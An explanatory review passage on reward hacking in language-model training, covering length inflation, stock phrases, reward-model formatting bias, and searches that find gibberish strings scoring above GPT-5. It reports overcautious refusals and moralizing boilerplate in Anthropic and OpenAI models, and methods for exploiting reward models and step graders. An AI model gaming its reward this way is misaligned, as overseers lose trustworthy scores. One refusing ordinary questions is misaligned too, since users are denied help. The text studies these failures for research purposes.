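Length inflation is the growth of answers without a matching gain in quality. It is usually milder than it was in *Rubric Dropout*. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and Wang and colleagues say its most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length.

### Why longer answers score higher

Raters often prefer the longer of two answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between pairs of answers, and the longer one won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. This preference is partly reasonable, because a longer answer can cover more. It may also partly reflect formatting, since longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, and both had larger coefficients than length when *RSI Arena* fitted the features together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000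 French-language votes, found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning.

A reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). In WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only 56% of the time. When a reward model trained on these comparisons scored eight answers to each question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72.

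To find out why, they tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, which suggests it learned little from them. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, both when it agreed with the raters and when it didn't. Length is easy to detect, and quality was hard to learn from these datasets. Much of the error therefore belongs to the model gap, even if it began with the raters.

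The policy can also add words more easily than substance. If the reference policy would end an answer at a certain point half the time, always continuing from there adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, of KL divergence. Always stating a correct fact that the reference policy would mention once in a thousand tries adds 6.9 nats. The policy would also need a different fact for the next question, while continuing to write works for nearly every question.

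### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these reward models. They sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, so that any remaining gain could not come from a shift to longer answers. They also used simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, to compare the trained Llama models with the starting ones.

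| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

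On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for about 98% of the reward gain. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With three times the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and length accounted for 85% of the gain. The method also attributes the reward gain from useful additions to length. For example, when asked what a magnet could separate, the original WebGPT policy wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained policy chose iron and aluminium nails and added a paragraph explaining why.

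The last row of the table comes from a test without a learned reward. The researchers set a target length L and gave each answer a reward of 1 − |length/L − 1|. With L = 156, an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on the reward models. But the judges didn't simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight drafts from the starting policy produced longer answers but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text.

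### The same exploit with a stronger reward model

These experiments used small models and noisy data, but answers also grew longer in training with a newer reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. Ordinary training used GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

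Their own method, group relative reward rescaling, reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. The extra thousand tokens were therefore not needed for the improvement. The method multiplies each answer's reward by

1 / (1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the discount. A hard question that draws long answers from the whole group thus has a larger allowance than an easy one. Because the discount is a multiplier, an answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short. If developers instead subtract a penalty for length, the policy can collect that part of the reward through brevity alone. Li and colleagues tried several strengths of such a penalty, and each time answers shortened rapidly while quality fell.

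For mathematics, α was set to 0.33, but for chat only to 0.00133. A chat answer of twice the average length therefore loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Even this small penalty can matter, because the chat reward is a raw score converted to a value between 0 and 1 by comparison with a reference answer. Once an average-length answer has a reward above about 0.9987, no improvement in quality can offset the penalty for doubling its length. Early in training, when rewards are lower, a small improvement can. This probably explains why answers under the new method first grew and then shrank, whereas under ordinary training they kept growing.

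The Arena-Hard-Auto scores aren't corrected for length, so the judge may have rewarded some padding too. A second benchmark, AlpacaEval, reports win rates adjusted for length. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. Training with rescaling raised the win rate to 44.1, with answers of 859 tokens. The decline under ordinary training looks like overoptimization, since the policy got worse by a measure that discounts length.

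### Reward models that now penalize length

Developers have also tried to remove the bias from the reward models themselves. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family (including the one Li and colleagues used), one from AllenAI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. The suspected biases included length, expressed uncertainty, an answer's position in a list and agreement with the user. For each bias, the researchers built answers that differed mainly in that respect and compared the scores.

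The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was the original or the verbose rewrite.

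The DeBERTa model chose the concise correct answer 49.5% of the time, about chance, and the verbose one 83.7% of the time. The four newer models showed the opposite bias, choosing the concise correct answer 75% to 85% of the time but the verbose one only 56% to 71%. The AllenAI model fell furthest, from 81.2% to 56.2%. Lengthening the correct answer thus made the newer models more likely to pick a short wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the bias toward length. However, another language model wrote the verbose versions, so some of the penalty may reflect that model's style rather than length.

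Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalized verbosity on mathematics problems, with accuracy falling from 75.2% to 67.7%, yet the policy that Li and colleagues trained against it doubled the length of its chat answers. Fein and colleagues' other tests suggest this was because the reward model slightly favored longer chat answers. When it scored 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, length and score had an average correlation of 0.13. A reward model can have opposite biases on different kinds of question, and a weak bias may be enough to lengthen answers when training acts on it for hundreds of steps.

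### Length and the five marks

Length increased steadily but usually did not reach an extreme value. An average of 2,343 tokens is long for a chat answer but well below the 8,192 the evaluation allowed.

Length inflation only partly counts as *an unnatural result*. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, one of Singhal and colleagues' trained policies gave a sensible reason, added remarks on safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". This is worse than the two-line answer it replaced, but still recognizably an answer. Developers do regard padding as a fault. For example, the rating form for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons, has checkboxes for irrelevant and repeated information.

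There is better evidence that selection by score is the cause. When Singhal and colleagues trained against a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores fell slightly with length, answers did not get longer. But the score is not always the cause. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on four problems it never solved received the same reward of −0.5 every time, so no answer could score higher by being longer. Longer answers still had a lower training loss, because the algorithm averages the loss over all the tokens and a long answer dilutes the penalty. Growth in length therefore does not prove that a reward model is biased.

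There is some evidence that forbidding one extreme can lead to another. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward led to extremely short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a less visible replacement, in which a policy under a length penalty becomes overconfident instead. The answers became extremely short because the designers had added a reward for brevity and the policy maximized it. This is not quite a case of the nearest unblocked strategy, since a very short answer is nothing like a padded one. Rescaling did not cause the same collapse.

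Length inflation fits the criterion of *worsening with stronger search* fairly well. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers from several methods that repeat rounds of training grew to between 2,400 and 3,300 tokens by the third round, while the methods' length-adjusted win rates stalled.

Russell's point about neglected variables applies here too, because the score leaves out the reader's time. Raters also spend time on long answers, but they are paid to read both answers in a comparison, while a user who wanted two sentences is not. Accuracy and politeness don't conflict directly, but longer answers take more of the reader's time, and a score that ignores this time does nothing to protect it.

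### A spurious correlation within ordinary text

A simpler account explains length inflation by a correlation in the training data, without the idea of an extreme. Longer answers there tended to be better, or at least more popular, so the policy moved towards the longer end of the answers it could already write. Statisticians call such a link a spurious correlation, and it can mislead a model even when none of its inputs are unusual. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) similarly describes known reward hacking as mostly working within meaningful text, through superficial features that correlate with high scores.

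If this account is right, breaking the correlation should remove most of the exploit. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from Stack until longer answers no longer won more often. The new policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the 203 it started with, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. But after the same treatment, the RLCD reward model still had a 0.62 correlation with length, and the WebGPT reward model was barely better than chance.

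Fein and colleagues found a single direction associated with length in each reward model's internal activations by subtracting the average for concise correct answers from the average for verbose ones. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before computing its score. This shrank the gap between verbose and concise answers from 34 points to less than 1 in the DeBERTa model, and from 25 points to about 6 in the AllenAI model. Because removing one direction eliminated most of the error, the error looks more like reliance on a misleading cue than a deep failure to represent what people want.

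Better scorers should also rely less on length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that an 8-billion-parameter judge favoured long, copy-pasted answers more than a 70-billion-parameter one did. *WorldPM* (2025) found that preference models gradually lost their length bias with more training. But the bias has not vanished. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards.

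The spurious correlation between length and reward explains why the score rises with length, but not where the policy stops lengthening its answers. Under a KL penalty, the policy gains from longer answers until the next token adds less reward than β times the divergence it adds. Without a penalty, it gains until the score stops rising or the answer reaches the length limit. If the score peaks at a moderate length, as Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward did by design, the correlation fully explains the length inflation. If the score keeps rising, the highest-scoring answer is the longest one possible, as edge instantiation predicts.

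Human preferences may have such a peak. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length, then weakened when the difference passed 100 words. *PARIKSHA* suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, so the weaker preference may not mean that readers had lost patience. A reward model may fail to reproduce the peak if few of its training answers are that long.

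### When length becomes an edge case

Some hand-written rewards keep rising with length. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes an experiment in which the reward was correctness plus the answer's length divided by the maximum length. By step 54, 52.9% of the answers were too long to finish. *Chart-RVR* (2025) also used a reward for longer reasoning, and its policies sometimes filled the space with line breaks and unrelated characters. That output is both extreme and unnatural, but neither paper's length reward was learned.

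The nearest equivalent with learned scores is in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on legal and financial questions, using other language models to grade each answer against a list of criteria. The training had no effective KL penalty and limited answers to 5,000 tokens. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens for legal questions and 2,400 for financial ones to about 4,900 for both. By the end, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run. This happened with every grader they used on these questions.

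Length clearly reaches an extreme in these runs, and an answer that breaks off before its conclusion is a poor result. But Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell useful elaboration from exploitation. A legal answer that meets a dozen criteria may need to be long, but a policy rewarded for each extra point also has little incentive to finish. In another run, with a weak grader and a smaller policy, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one, so length can go to either extreme.

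Raising the limit would help separate the two readings. If answers settled at 7,000 tokens when 20,000 were available, the score would have a peak within the ordinary range. If they grew to 20,000 and the added text was worthless, length would be a clear case of edge instantiation. Singhal and colleagues did something like this on Stack, allowing 256 tokens instead of the 128 in their starting code, and the trained policy's answers still reached the limit. But 256 tokens is only a few paragraphs, and many good technical answers are longer.

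## Hedging boilerplate and other stock phrases

A policy can also raise its score by repeating the same few words in many different answers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. Frequency alone doesn't make a phrase a tic, because a medical answer may need to recommend a doctor and a technical one may need to repeat a term. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so most of the evidence comes from developers' accounts and smaller experiments.

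### How one phrase can spread to every answer

Suppose that a phrase adds a bonus b to the reward of any answer containing it, whatever the prompt. The reference policy uses the phrase in one answer in a thousand, regardless of what else the answer contains. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(b/β). With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 puts the phrase in 13% of answers, a bonus of 0.7 in 52%, and a bonus of 1 in 96%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 1 means that raters prefer an answer with the phrase to an otherwise equal one 73% of the time. A moderate preference among raters can therefore lead the policy to use the phrase in nearly every answer.

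Training also finds such a phrase easily because, like extra length, it can raise the reward on every prompt. The usual procedure does little to discourage the repetition, since raters and reward models judge answers to one prompt at a time. A rater who likes a kind sentence can't tell that the policy also wrote it to the last thousand users. The KL penalty does discourage this, but in this example the penalty for using the phrase every time is only about 6.9 nats per answer.

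### Refusals and reassurance at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic ran into this problem while training the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers compared pairs of the assistant's responses. For helpfulness, they asked for help and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the worse response. Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

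Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. A policy can probably score very well on harmful prompts just by recognizing them and answering "I can't answer that". Because the crowdworkers had picked the worse response each time, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but little about what a thoughtful reply would look like. More data of the same kind might not have helped, because a refusal is hard to improve on if it counts as the least harmful response.

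The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Suppose a stock refusal scores 2 points more than an ordinary answer on a harmful prompt and 1 point less on a harmless one, and the policy can't yet tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Refusing everything then gains 0.5 points on average if half the prompts are harmful, but loses 0.25 if only a quarter are. A policy that could tell them apart would refuse only the harmful ones under either mix.

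Later that year, Bai, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. This model received two responses and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful response, and gave each response a probability of being better. Policies trained on these labels almost never evaded a question, but when the team trained them for too long, some became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, and some added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. One prompt asked whether white people are superior to other races. The policy correctly said no and explained the harm that racism does, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

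The team called this Goodharting and listed several changes that seemed to help, though it judged them by reading responses rather than by measurement. It rewrote principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses, used all 16 principles instead of one, and made the labels less certain.

The last of these changes follows from the training loss. If a label gives the preferred response a probability p, the loss is lowest when that response leads by log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.6 the lead is 0.41, and for p = 0.99 it is 4.6. For p = 1 the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. In a policy trained with β = 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 58, and a lead of 4.6 multiplies them by about 10²⁰.

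When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two responses, it nearly always gave one of them a probability close to 100%, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Clamping limits how strongly each label can favor one response, but it doesn't cap the reward score, since small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons.

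*Constitutional AI* also suggests that the older refusals came partly from the rater gap. The first crowdworkers judged only harm, and nobody had told them to mark down evasive answers. Later crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. They rated the older kind of assistant worse on harmlessness late in its training than earlier, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The reward model had learned what the first group approved of, and the developers had since decided they wanted something else.

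Stock caution was still a complaint in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI said the previous version could seem overly cautious or preachy, and that the new one made fewer unnecessary refusals and toned down moralizing preambles. 9to5Mac cited "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the phrases OpenAI had cut back. These complaints resemble Anthropic's, but the resemblance doesn't establish that a reward model caused the behavior.

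### The goblins

The best-documented example is ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin", mostly in metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, a new model in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked the team to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single "little goblin" could be charming, and the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

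The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI investigated again. The "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose, told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting. OpenAI reasoned that if the mentions reflected a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly.

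The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned the creatures without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt during training. A policy uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit reinforced under one prompt can carry over to others.

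OpenAI also described a loop that could spread the habit further. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The policy then mentions goblins more often, and developers use some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example text. The next model starts with a stronger habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

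OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, despite never having a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbade mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

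OpenAI doesn't fully describe what computed the "reward signal" it mentions. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI publication, distinguishes reward models trained on human preferences from language models that follow a written list of criteria. If a trained reward model computed the Nerdy reward, people may have liked the creatures in the examples they compared, or the model may have learned to treat creatures as a sign of playfulness. If a language model with a list of criteria computed it, the preference for creatures could have arisen without any rater seeing a goblin. OpenAI explains how the habit grew but not why the reward favored creatures in the first place.

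### Apologies, bold text and lists

The apology case does involve a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustrated example and doesn't report how often the policy apologized or how far its score rose.

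Other reward models have learned the opposite. Sodhi and colleagues trained a language model to write lists of criteria until a judge following them agreed closely with a given reward model, and did this for two of OpenAI's reward models. The criteria for the one based on ordinary users' preferences suggested that it may penalize excessive caution. The criteria for the one based on experts' preferences favored refusals of under 60 words, with no "apology overkill". Some reward models also penalize expressed doubt. Reward models therefore don't all favor apologies, and which stock phrases score well depends on the data behind each model.

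A small amount of data can be enough to bias a reward model toward a format. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of at most 71,600 comparisons. They then added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, and always labeled the formatted one as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs for each format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted response about half the time.

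| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The smallest share, 0.14%, is about 100 pairs at most. So few were enough likely in part because the responses in each planted pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit the labels only by learning to score formatting. The rest of the data had no formatted responses left to contradict this. Ordinary data can produce an even stronger bias, even though it is less one-sided. A reward model trained on data with nothing removed or planted chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%.

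Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model with both planted biases. Methods that repeatedly sampled and scored new answers from the current policy amplified the formatting more than a method that trained once on a fixed set of answers. After 20,000 prompts, one of the repeated-sampling methods was about as biased as the fixed-set method after 60,000. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data, and the reward model trained on the remainder was less accurate.

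### Frequency and extremity

How often a phrase appears across a policy's answers is easy to confuse with how far a single answer is from normal. "You are valued" is an ordinary English sentence, and it looks strange only because the policy gives it to almost everyone who sends a hostile prompt. In catastrophic Goodhart, by contrast, the outputs are extreme but very rare.

Yudkowsky's examples concern single outcomes, such as a flooded workshop. A stock phrase involves *an extreme value* only if the whole policy counts as the solution and the share of answers containing the phrase counts as a feature, with a limit of 100%. One argument for this reading is that developers train and release policies rather than single answers. The reward also leaves out variety across answers, so Russell's remark about neglected variables suggests that the policy will lose variety whenever repetition scores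 even slightly higher. But the harm is mild, because the user still gets a good answer with a useless sentence at the end.

Stock refusals fit edge instantiation better, because they replace the answer. They resemble the result of maximizing a safety score that leaves out usefulness. Anthropic's reward model had learned from comparisons of both usefulness and safety, so usefulness wasn't missing entirely. However, Bai and colleagues suspect that such models first classify a conversation as being about one or the other, then score it on that basis. If so, usefulness had little effect on the score once a prompt looked harmful.

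The two goals also compete directly, which is a condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A refusal may be close to the true maximum of the harmlessness score. Whether it is also *an unnatural result* depends on the prompt. Declining to help with a bank robbery is sensible, but recommending therapy to someone who is slightly annoyed is not.

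Nobody has shown that the goblins maximize the reward. OpenAI compared outputs with and without creatures and found that those with creatures tended to score higher. That doesn't show that more creatures would score higher still, or that the highest-scoring answer contains any. A direct test would add one, five and then fifty creatures to the same answer and score each version. If the score peaked at one, the goblins would be a small bias that training had spread widely. If it kept rising, the highest-scoring answer would be full of goblins, which would be much closer to Yudkowsky's smiley faces. The same test would work for apologies, where the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe suggests, but doesn't prove, that the score kept rising.

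The evidence for *selection by score* is strongest where the Nerdy reward applied. The goblins in GPT-5.5 may come more from imitating examples that earlier models wrote. In that case, the original reward helped create the habit, but no later reward had to favor it. Other tics may have a similar history. Wu and colleagues cite research by Juzek and Ward, who found 21 words overused in scientific abstracts and suspected preference training, but could not determine the mechanism.

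There is little sign of *a new extreme when someone forbids the old one*. At Anthropic, reassurance may have replaced refusals, since it appeared after they had gone, but the team had also changed the source of the labels and the starting model, so the cause is unclear. OpenAI found the raccoons and pigeons alongside the goblins, and doesn't report that they appeared only after a ban. The Codex instruction also covers "other animals or creatures", perhaps to block the nearest alternatives in advance, but it acts on a finished model, when no training process was searching for another word that would score as well.

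The habits tend to grow with more training, as the criterion of *worsening with stronger search* requires. Anthropic's boilerplate appeared in over-trained policies, and Zhang and colleagues' policies used more formatting as training continued. Mentions of goblins also became more common from one OpenAI release to the next, but OpenAI changed much else between releases. Part of that growth probably came from reused data rather than a harder search for reward.

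## Nonsense strings that score highly

Padding, reassurance and goblins are all ordinary language, but some reward models also give high scores to text that nobody would write on purpose. Stiennon and colleagues published an early example in 2020. Their paper on summarization ends with eight summaries by their most heavily optimized policy, which was about 250 nats from the reference policy.

### "pls halp"

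One Reddit user complained that a landlord hadn't repaired a fridge that broke a month earlier. The policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". The other seven summaries follow nearly the same template. All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoght", and six contain the word "stubbornly". Another user, summarizing his own post, wrote only that he would like to learn gymnastics, but the policy's summary describes him as stubbornly postponing it and wanting to change this "policy".

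Stiennon and colleagues called these summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but noted that they still give the rough gist of each post.

The reward model behind these strings had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team's tests of its main reward models suggest that the policy put a plea for help in almost every summary because closing questions raised the score. The team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose users aren't asking for advice. A reward model of the same size scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time. Many other posts in the data do ask for advice, so a closing question was probably a sign of a good summary there.

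A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, made this mistake only about 25% of the time, which suggests that the smaller model's size was the problem. But the larger model did worse when the team compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the repeated title higher 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the small model. Stiennon and colleagues blamed overoptimization on the reward model's limited capacity and on its training data, which had few comparisons and a narrow range of summaries.

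### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Six years later, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* described a search for high-scoring nonsense in a much stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues had used the same model in their experiments on length. It ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models rank answers.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the only feedback. They applied no KL penalty and designed the search so that the text it tried was not natural language. They ran two versions of the search and tested each on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

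| Response | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A response from the second search repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

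Real raters would choose GPT-5's answer practically every time, so the error lies in the model gap.

Random tokens scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers on average, and no random response beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The reward model therefore gives nonsense low scores in general, and the search found particular strings that score highly. This rules out the possibility that the strings score highly only because they are unfamiliar. A reward model learns from text that people or language models wrote, so it might have given arbitrary scores to anything unlike that text.

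The second search's progress supports this. Before training, its strings averaged −18.15, and only 9 of the 800 outscored GPT-5. By the end, all 800 did. The text was meaningless at both stages, so the improvement came from selection by score. This is cleaner evidence for that mark than anything in the research on length or stock phrases, where the policy's original tendencies and the raters' tastes also contribute.

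The trained policy also produced high-scoring strings reliably, unlike the policies in catastrophic Goodhart. Its eight scores for a prompt spanned less than two points on average.

The researchers shortened the strings from the first search by cutting tokens from the end, then scored them again. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and even pieces of 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7. At 2,048 tokens, the longest response the search allowed, the average was above +30. The researchers suggest that the reward model responds to the pattern only when there is enough of it. The final 256 tokens might also contain something that matters by itself, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

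A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, had similar flaws. GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12 and random tokens −7.94, while gibberish from the two searches averaged +16.86 and +14.81.

This is the clearest evidence so far for Yudkowsky's claim about where the maximum lies. The maximum score on these prompts is at least as high as the gibberish's, and GPT-5's answers scored far below that. However, the researchers compared the gibberish with only one GPT-5 answer per prompt and did not search equally hard for good answers with high scores, so a fluent answer might also reach +44. The study also doesn't show that ordinary training would arrive at such strings, since training usually starts from fluent text and penalizes the policy for moving away from it.

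### Graders that check each step

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers use them to train language models to reason, because step scores show in more detail where an argument went wrong.

The researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The only reward was a grader's score between 0 and 1. With a small Skywork grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a larger Qwen grader, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because the problems were probably too hard for such a small policy, but the scores should have stayed low too.

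Under the Qwen grader, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That grader identifies the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its worst step. A sentence without any mathematics contains no wrong step. The score also depended little on the question, falling by only 0.07 on average when Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left the solution.

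Under the Skywork grader, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much of its gain came from wording, the researchers rephrased its solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. The starting policy scored 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, but the rephrased solutions scored 0.472. About 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest remained after rephrasing, although accuracy had hardly changed during training.

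Testing the grader on ordinary solutions might not have revealed this. When the researchers rephrased solutions that no one had optimized, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader changed by only 0.02 on average. The smaller grader may be more sensitive to wording, but training could also have found phrases that affect the score much more than ordinary phrases do.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for short strings that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. Against the small Skywork grader, the strings they found were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A string of 100 tokens raised the average score of eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The best result against the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader was a rise from 0.320 to 0.389. Against the Qwen grader, a string of 100 tokens lowered the average slightly.

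Size seems to have helped the Skywork grader. The Qwen grader resisted the strings completely but gave a perfect score to an empty promise, so a reward model that withstands one kind of search may fail against another.

### Retraining on the failures

If these flaws are errors of fit, developers should be able to remove them by adding the failures to the training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. They reasoned that such a response was probably both strange and bad.

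They first attacked three leading reward models and found a different flaw in each. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model to responses without punctuation. People compared these responses with ordinary ones that the same model had scored lower, and judged the higher-scoring response worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

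Ordinary training does this much less often. When the researchers trained a policy for three times the optimal duration, people judged its higher-scoring responses worse in only 18% to 24% of cases. In a related experiment, such policies often wrote good responses with small quirks, like too much formatting.

Llama 405B, used as a judge, recognized only 24% of the failures found in the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while people recognized 83%. The reward model was also based on Llama, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

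For the retraining, Bukharin and colleagues used their own 8-billion-parameter reward models. They paired about 1,000 of the bad responses with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary ones as better, and added these pairs to the original comparisons. They trained a new reward model on the combined data, searched it for flaws, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer worked.

A policy trained against the retrained reward model also kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, though its best performance was only slightly better. Adding many more bad responses made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to the responses' lack of variety. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

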